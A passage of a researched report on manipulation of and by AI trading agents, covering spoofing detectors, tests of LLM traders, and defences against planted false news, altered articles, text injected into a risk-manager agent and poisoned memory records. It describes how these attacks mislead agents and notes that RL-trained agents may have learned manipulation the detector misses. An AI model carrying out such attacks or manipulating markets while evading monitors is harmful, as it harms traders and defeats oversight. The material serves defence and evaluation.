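so a $1,000 profit from a sequence that scores 0.8 counts as only $200. In another version, the detector made suspicious actions less likely.

| Agent | Average detector score | Daily profit | Daily loss of a typical book reader |
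|---|---|---|---|
| Unable to cancel | 0.00 | $405 | $1,776 |
| No guidance | 0.76 | $61,764 | $756,587 |
| Adjusted reward | 0.07 | $19,987 | $86,130 |
| Suspicious actions less likely | 0.04 | $21,871 | $83,964 |

Byrd concludes that the guided agents stayed profitable without learning to spoof. But they earned about 50 times as much as the agent that couldn't cancel, and book readers still lost far more to them than to that agent. The guided agents may have found a kind of manipulation that the detector doesn't recognize, and Byrd acknowledges that the method can't prevent such behaviour.

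Researchers and regulators have suggested several ways to deal with the problem of intent:

- Judge orders by their effects, as the EU does. This covers an algorithm that has no intent, but it exposes honest traders to more accusations.
- Make firms test their algorithms. Byrd suggests that regulators recommend or require a set of detectors for unwanted behaviour. Tsaknaki and colleagues call for more careful design of the rewards that trading algorithms learn from.
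- Supervise the agents while they trade. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) proposes a modular framework for this and uses spoofing as its case study.
- Limit what any algorithm can do, whatever its purpose. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, reports that US and EU rules already require limits on orders before they reach the market, a way to shut an algorithm down, monitoring for manipulation and detailed records.

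Limits and testing seem the most practical for a firm, because neither requires anyone to establish the intent behind an algorithm's trades. But a limit that blocks manipulation can also block honest trading.

### Testing controls on AI trading agents

Nandi and colleagues built TradeGauntlet, a simulated exchange, to measure this trade-off. It runs different controls on the same price path and records every order, rejection, trade and alert. The researchers first tested two language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, in 1,680 sessions of 12 minutes each. Every minute, the model received the order book and its own position, then chose its orders. Its task was to either buy 40 lots cheaply or make a market.

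One control was a sentence reminding the model to behave properly. The other was a set of limits that rejected an order if it

- exceeded twice the market's usual depth, alone or together with the account's other orders on that side
- added a third price level on one side
- would trade with another of the account's own orders.

Neither model triggered an alert in the buying task. In market making, every alert came from a model trading with itself, which can create a false impression of activity but is not spoofing.

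| Control | Sonnet: sessions with an alert | Sonnet: lots bought and sold | Haiku: sessions with an alert | Haiku: lots bought and sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 30 | 22.9 | 2 of 120 | 13.3 |
| Reminder | 2 of 30 | 20.4 | 1 of 120 | 10.9 |
| Limits | 0 of 30 | 18.1 | 0 of 120 | 14.0 |
| Both | 0 of 30 | 18.7 | 0 of 120 | 10.5 |

The limits removed every alert, but only by blocking the trades that would have caused one. They also reduced Sonnet's trading by about 15%. Of the 89 rejections, 63 came from the limit on price levels and only 16 from the ban on self-trading. A firm worried about self-trading could keep only that ban and probably avoid most of the reduction in trading. The reminder helped Sonnet without a detectable loss of trading, but made Haiku trade less with no detectable benefit.

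Because the language models never spoofed, the researchers tested the limits against strategies from their automated search. They compared the best strategies found with and without a cap on total orders. A cap at twice the usual depth reduced the gain from false orders by roughly 40%. When only orders near the best price could affect the market, the reduction ranged from nothing to 24%. A test in a separate simulator suggests why a cap may achieve so little. In that test, false orders at six times the usual depth moved the price no more than false orders equal to the usual depth, so a spoofer could shrink its orders and lose little of their effect.

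A stricter cap, equal to the usual depth, reduced the gain by about 60% to 67% in the main tests. But it almost completely shut out two honest market makers, and a program that bought on a schedule completed 20 percentage points less of its order. The looser cap did not affect that program, but it reduced one market maker's trading volume by 31%, with no detectable change in profit.

The "gain" in these tests counts only the benefit from moving the price. The manipulative strategies generally lost money overall because they paid the bid-ask spread on their genuine trades. The estimates of how prices respond come from five stocks on a single day in 2012.

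The tests provide little evidence about language models that set out to manipulate markets. The researchers asked Sonnet to design a spoofing strategy that would evade the detectors, and it refused in all 240 rounds, but they tried only one model and one wording. A person can also find such strategies with an ordinary search program instead of a language model.

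## Deciding which defences to use for AI agents

Most defences for LLM agents come from older learning systems, where each relied on an assumption about the market. A median works when most of the data haven't been manipulated, and a second opinion helps when it comes from someone who hasn't read the same rumour. A firm that borrows a defence should check whether its assumption still holds for an agent that reads text.

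### Removing inputs the agent doesn't need

An ordinary pricing program doesn't read market commentary, so the commentary can't mislead it. If the program's numerical data include everything it needs to set a price, reading commentary wouldn't improve its prices.

Lee and Park applied the idea to LLM pricing agents by deleting lines of commentary before the agent received them. Separately, they tested limits on the agent's prices. The table shows how well each defence worked against one false sentence about weak demand. On the profit index, 1 is a joint monopoly, 0 is ordinary competition, and −1.95 means the firms only break even.

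| Model | No attack | Attack, no defence | Attack, commentary deleted | Attack, price limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | −1.95 | 0.61 | −1.52 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | −1.88 | 0.08 | −1.60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.72 | −0.41 | 0.59 | −1.09 |

Deleting the commentary undid most of the damage. GPT-4o recovered the least, although its text no longer contained the false sentence. Each figure averages five runs that varied widely, so chance may explain some of that gap.

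No commentary could have been useful in this simulation, because demand never changed. Real demand does change, and a firm that deletes all commentary gives up early warnings of it. For example, if a factory that employs half a town announces that it will close, a local shop's agent could learn this from the news weeks before the shop's sales fall.

The deletion program also finds commentary by its label, so it would miss a sentence pasted into another field. A safer program would pass on only the fields the agent needs and check that each numeric field contains only a number.

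### Limiting the agent's actions

A limit on an agent's actions can work even if nobody recognizes a false signal, as long as the firm can tolerate the worst outcome the limit allows.

Lee and Park's price limits didn't meet that condition. The agent had to charge between $1.00, its cost per unit, and $2.50, and could change its price by at most 15% a round. An agent that starts at $1.66 can cut its price to $1.41, then $1.20, then $1.02 in three rounds of a 300-round simulation. The floor stops it from selling at a loss but allows it to earn almost nothing, and GPT-4o's index of −1.60 is not far above the break-even figure.

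A higher floor would have helped more. If both firms charged $1.40, slightly below the competitive price of about $1.47, the simulation's demand formula would give an index of about −0.28. But the firm itself must lower the floor when costs or demand really fall.

Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse with the limits than without them. Lee and Park stated the limits in the agent's instructions and also enforced them with a program, but they didn't test the two separately. Mentioning $1.00 in the instructions may have drawn the agent's prices towards it. A firm could avoid that risk by enforcing limits without telling the agent about them.

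### Filtering text

A filter needs false signals to differ from genuine ones in some way it can measure. Wang and Saxena argue that a filter can't rely on this if it judges each news item by its text alone. Their argument has four steps:

1. A filter that sees only the text must treat identical texts alike.
2. A false report can read exactly like a true one. "Police arrested the chief executive this morning" may be true of one company and false of another.
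3. For such reports, the filter must therefore block both the true and the false or let both through.
4. Blocking the features that make false reports persuasive, such as a named source and an urgent tone, doesn't help, because genuine breaking news has them too.

The second step depends on the attacker's skill. Suppose 30% of false reports contain a telltale flaw and the other 70% read exactly like true ones. A perfect flaw detector would block 30% of false reports and no true ones. Any filter that blocks more false reports must also block some true ones, and the share of false reports it blocks can exceed the share of true reports it blocks by at most 30 percentage points.

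Zhang and Stadie tested a filter that removed any passage the forecasting model classified as fabricated. It removed 99.7% of the invented articles, which evidently had telltale features. The share of opposing forecasts that the attack reversed fell from 74% to 23%, close to the rate without any attack.

The researchers then took genuine articles and changed one fact in each. The filter removed 35% of these and 34% of genuine passages, so it could hardly tell them apart. The altered articles reversed 32% of opposing forecasts with or without the filter. Invented articles reverse more than twice as many against an undefended forecaster, so the filter still forces an attacker to use a weaker attack.

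Models are better at comparing passages than at judging each one separately. When Zhang and Stadie told models that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, the models identified it 94% of the time. But a deployed agent isn't told how many of its passages are false.

Lu and Zhang tried a filter that needs less computation, based on perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model. Text written by a model is usually more predictable than human writing. A threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of genuine articles caught every false article. But when the attacker's model chose its words more randomly, the filter caught only 31%, and the false articles that got through changed 67% of the forecasts they could have changed.

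Keeping only the most relevant articles can make a forecaster easier to mislead. False articles written for a particular question scored 5.8 out of 6 for relevance, compared with 3.4 for genuine ones. One of Lu and Zhang's forecasters kept up to ten articles, of which 4.1 were false on average. A stricter one kept up to five, of which 3.7 were false on average. The stricter forecaster was more accurate without an attack but slightly easier to mislead.

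Lee and Park trained classifiers on the internal activations of four open models instead of on the text. The simplest type separated attacked inputs from normal ones perfectly in all eleven tests. But the normal inputs contained no commentary, so the tests show that the classifiers can detect an added sentence, not that they can distinguish a false sentence from a true one.

Wang and Saxena's argument doesn't apply to a defence that also uses information outside the text, such as the identity of the source, confirmation from elsewhere or market data. Market data can expose invented indicators, but it is a poor check on reports of false events, because the price will seem to confirm a report if other agents have already traded on it.

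### Splitting the evidence and taking a median

A median protects a forecaster only while false observations are in the minority. If eight copies of a forecaster each make a prediction, an attacker has to mislead about half of them to reverse the median.

Copies that search the same archive may all find the same article. Zhang and Stadie therefore divided the archive into eight parts and let each copy search only one. With a single false article, this cut reversals to 14%, from 82% when all eight copies had read it.

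An attacker can get round the partition by publishing more articles. Four versions of the story, written from different angles, reached 36% of the copies and reversed 38% of opposing forecasts. The same forecaster did no worse without the partition, with 33% reversed.

Adding the text filter to each part protected the forecaster much better:

| False articles in the archive | Reversals with partition only | Reversals with partition and filter |
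|---|---|---|
| 1 invented | 15% | 11% |
| 4 invented, from different angles | 38% | 11% |
| 4 with one altered fact | 17% | 7% |
| 8 with one altered fact | 19% | 14% |
| 16 with one altered fact | 26% | 18% |

Rerunning the forecaster without an attack reversed 9% of its forecasts, so the combined defence fully stopped both four-article attacks. It partly failed against sixteen articles. On 38% of the questions, most of the eight copies still had a false article after filtering, which is when a median stops working. The sixteen-article test covered only 42 questions, so the true reversal rate could be well above or below 18%.

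This protection has major drawbacks. It changed 29% of decisions when nobody was attacking, whereas rerunning the undefended forecaster changed 9%. It discarded 39% of the genuine passages it read, and each forecast took 48 calls to a language model. The firm must also control the archive, so the defence is unsuitable for agents that search the open web.

Lu and Zhang tested a version that needs no partition. Their forecaster made one forecast from each article it had found, plus one without any articles, and took the median. A single false article changed 18% of the forecasts it could have changed, which was little more than random variation. Five false articles changed 52%, because most of the roughly seven forecasts were then based on false articles. This version could be worth using just because it made their small models more accurate when nobody was attacking. Those models became too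 optimistic when they read many articles together.

### Adding more agents

Several analysts make better decisions than one if they make different mistakes. If three analysts are each independently right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If all three believe the same false post, the majority is wrong too.

Wang and Saxena compared a single trading agent with three kinds of team on eight stocks. In the chain, a news analyst reported to a risk evaluator, who reported to a trader. In the central design, three analysts covering company finances, price patterns and market mood reported to an aggregator, which summarized their views for the trader. In the debate, three analysts exchanged views over two rounds, and the trader read the whole discussion. These are the shares of trials in which the attack changed the trader's action:

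| Attack | Single agent | Chain | Central aggregator | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False event report | 100% | 12% | 12% | 100% |
| Invented indicators | 88% | 28% | 3% | 78% |
| Misleading selection of evidence | 62% | 47% | 20% | 88% |
| **Average over five attacks** | **75%** | **28%** | **9%** | **74%** |

The false story reached at least one analyst's report in every run of every team. The aggregator compared it with the other analysts' assessments and the genuine indicators, then gave the trader a cautious summary. In the debate, the analysts lost the independence that makes a group useful because they read one another's views. The story spread among them until the trader saw three analysts who seemed to agree.

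The 9% figure doesn't show whether the central design would still act on true breaking news, which Wang and Saxena didn't test. If a cautious summary leads the trader to ignore a false report of an arrest, it may also lead the trader to ignore a true one. Wang and Saxena did check that the design made the same decisions as a single agent when there was no attack, but the agent would have traded only one of the eight stocks that day.

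A central aggregator doesn't always work this well. In *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, Na, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested teams of agents on five assets in early 2026, with false stories making up 10% of the news. With GPT-4.1, a central decision-maker followed 6% of attacks meant to cause a sale and 24% of those meant to cause a purchase. With a Qwen model, the figures were 17% and 67%, though the 67% comes from only 45 cases. Teams were still safer overall than single agents. The success rate of attacks meant to cause a purchase fell from 70% with one GPT-4.1 agent to between 29% and 48% with a team.

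Na and colleagues also tested a majority vote among three analysts, one of which read the false news. With GPT-4.1, the vote blocked nearly every attack meant to trigger a sale, but 44% of those meant to trigger a purchase succeeded. On about 45% of the days, at least one honest analyst already recommended buying, so the attacker needed only one more vote. When the attacker misled two of the three analysts, the success rate rose to 69%. A firm should therefore measure how often its honest analysts disagree before relying on a vote.

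The last agent in the sequence needs extra protection. When an attacker could insert text into the input of the risk manager, the agent that made the final decision, 96% to 99% of attacks succeeded whatever the other agents had concluded. Such an attack requires more access than posting news, but the success rate is a good reason to put the final check in an ordinary program.

In *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested designs that force a team of agents to weigh opposing evidence. They replayed one month of Apple's share price to GPT-4o-mini agents and made 15% to 75% of the social media posts falsely negative.

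| Design | Change in the month's return, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Single agent | −5.2 to −6.2 |
| One coordinator for three analysts | −0.6 to −4.4 |
| One coordinator argues for buying, one for selling | −0.1 to −1.3 |
| Three coordinators, each combining two kinds of evidence | +0.1 to −1.1 |

In the last design, one coordinator's forecasts hardly changed, presumably because it combined news with company finances and gave little weight to the posts. The designs ranked in a similar order with a small Qwen model. But the attacker never touched the news or financial data, and Sua and colleagues didn't let the attacker adapt. An attacker who could reach two kinds of evidence would probably do better, as in the majority vote.

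### Using a stronger model

A better analyst can notice that a report contradicts other evidence only if that evidence is available. This is why GPT-4o rejected invented indicators but still accepted false reports of an arrest.

Overall, Wang and Saxena's five attacks misled GPT-5 about as often as they misled GPT-4o. GPT-5 ignored the false report of an arrest for two stocks it didn't hold, but for three stocks it held, false reports reversed its decision in 33% to 100% of trials.

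Newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, did no better in Zhang and Stadie's tests, though the task was different. The choice of model can also undo the benefit of using a team. The rebuilt AIA Forecaster followed the false article in 54% of cases when it used three other models and in 96% when it used Grok 4.20. A firm that uses a more recent model should run its own tests.

### Checking sources and requiring confirmation

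Human traders judge an article partly by who published it, but Lu and Zhang's forecasters ignored the publisher's label. A separate program must therefore check the source before the agent reads the article.

The simplest check is a list of approved publishers. Lu and Zhang allowed only the 2,000 most frequent publishers in their archive, which stopped all false articles from unknown websites. But the attacker could write the publisher's name on each article. When the false articles carried an approved name, 77% of the attacks succeeded, as many as without the list.

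A digital signature is harder to fake. It shows that a message came from whoever holds a certain secret key and that nobody has altered it since. An agent that accepted only reports signed by the Associated Press would have ignored the false 2013 tweet, unless the hackers had also stolen the signing key.

A signature doesn't show that a report is true. The false takeover offer for Avon appeared on the regulator's own website. Zhang and Stadie cite a 2021 case in which a press-release service distributed a fake announcement that Walmart was partnering with the cryptocurrency litecoin. Litecoin rose about 30% before Walmart denied it. A signature from the service would have made that release look more reliable. Many true stories also begin as unsigned posts, and an agent that waits for a signature will trade on them late. Wang and Saxena propose signed sources but haven't tested them, and say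 the necessary infrastructure doesn't exist yet.

Requiring a second source protects an agent if the sources are independent. Suppose two outlets each publish a false story about a given company 1% of the time. If they work separately, both will be wrong 0.01% of the time, but if one copies the other, both will be wrong 1% of the time. This kind of copying happened in April 2025, when several outlets repeated a false headline about tariffs.

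*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a review of academic trading schemes, found none that both checks where a report came from and compares it with other sources. It suggests counting sources by their independent origins, then testing the rule against an attacker who can easily create new sources. A simple version would treat near-identical articles as one. Zhang and Stadie expect this to defeat the attack that uses many copies, but nobody has measured how much genuine news it would discard.

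### Capping trades on unconfirmed news

A firm can let its agent act on unconfirmed news but limit the size of the trade. Wang and Saxena outline a program that gives each report a trust score from 0 to 1, based on the agent's market data and agreement between sources. It then applies

largest trade = trust score × usual limit.

Suppose the usual limit is $16,000 and a post with a score of 0.1 reports a takeover. The agent can buy $1,600 of shares. If the report is false and the price falls 10%, the agent loses $160 instead of $1,600.

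The cap must cover all unconfirmed reports together. Otherwise an attacker can publish ten posts and trigger the full $16,000 trade, much as the pricing agents reached their floor in small steps. The firm also has to accept slower reactions to true bad news. If the agent holds $10,000 of shares and can sell only $1,000 before the price falls 30%, it loses $2,700 on the remaining $9,000.

Nobody has tested such a cap on an LLM agent. Yan and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. Their agent with a fixed sequence of steps stayed profitable despite false news, and its largest holding averaged 13% of its portfolio, compared with 41% for their more flexible agent. But the two agents differed in other ways, so this doesn't show that smaller positions kept the first one profitable.

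A separate program should enforce the loss limit without waiting for the language model. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* found no public release that enforces a loss limit outside the model among the trading schemes it reviewed.

### Checking what enters memory

A trading program can usually trust its own records, because only the program writes to them. An LLM agent may save notes based on whatever it reads, so an outsider can influence its records without access to the computer it runs on.

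False records can do more damage than false news. Yan and colleagues altered an agent's record of what it owned, so that it always seemed to hold a particular stock. The agent kept selling shares it didn't have, which meant borrowing shares it would later have to buy back. The market rose, and the agent lost 61% of its money in a month. A separate log showed the true holdings throughout, so a program that compared the two records before each order would have found the mismatch immediately.

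News and lessons are harder to check because there is no official log of what is true. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* calls for memory that records who wrote each entry, quarantines unverified entries and can undo decisions influenced by a false one. For example, if a publisher withdraws a report of fraud, the system should find and delete every note based on it, then reconsider any resulting trades. These measures are also untested, and they wouldn't stop an agent from learning the wrong lesson from a misleading selection of true records, as happened in Pan and colleagues' study.

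### A checklist for deployers

The steps below begin with measures that are cheap and don't require anyone to recognize false text.

1. Remove text that the agent can do without, and check the format of what remains.
2. Use a separate program to limit prices, positions and total losses. Calculate the worst result the limits allow, including after many small steps.
3. Take the agent's holdings from the broker's records before every order.
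4. Give all unconfirmed news one small trading allowance, and raise it only when a source with a separate origin confirms the report.
5. Record the source of every memory entry, quarantine unverified ones and rehearse removing a false one.
6. If decisions can wait, add an aggregator that compares analysts with different evidence. Don't let the analysts see one another's conclusions first.
7. If the firm controls its news archive, try partitioning and filtering it, and check how much genuine news this discards.
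8. Test the whole system with unlabelled false reports from an attacker who knows the defences. Include true breaking news, and repeat some runs without an attack to measure random changes.

The final test should measure an attack's financial effect as well as how many decisions it changes. In Na and colleagues' tests, taking over the risk manager changed 97% of decisions, but a typical change had no effect on the portfolio's value.

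| Defence | Condition | Evidence for LLM agents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing commentary | Numbers contain all the agent needs | GPT-4o's profit index rose from −1.88 to 0.08 | Misses true warnings |
| Price limits | The firm can afford the worst allowed price | Large losses remained, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse | Slower response to real changes |
| Text filter | False reports read differently from true ones | Stopped invented articles but not altered ones | Removed 34% of genuine passages |
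| Partition, filter and median | False articles reach a minority of forecasts | Stopped four articles, weakened at sixteen | Changed 29% of normal decisions, with 48 model calls per forecast |
| Central aggregator | Analysts have other evidence to compare | Cut success from 75% to 9% in one study, with mixed results in another | Extra delay, and may ignore true breaking news |
| Debate | Analysts judge independently | No protection, at 74% | Extra delay |
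| Stronger model | The text contains a contradiction to find | GPT-4o 44%, GPT-5 45% | Higher price per decision |
| Signed sources | The signer is honest and keeps the key safe | Untested | Misses unsigned true reports |
| Independent confirmation | Sources have separate origins | Untested | Delay |
| Cap on unconfirmed news | One cap covers all such reports | Untested | Slow exit after true bad news |
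| Memory checks | Each entry has a traceable source | Untested | Slower learning |
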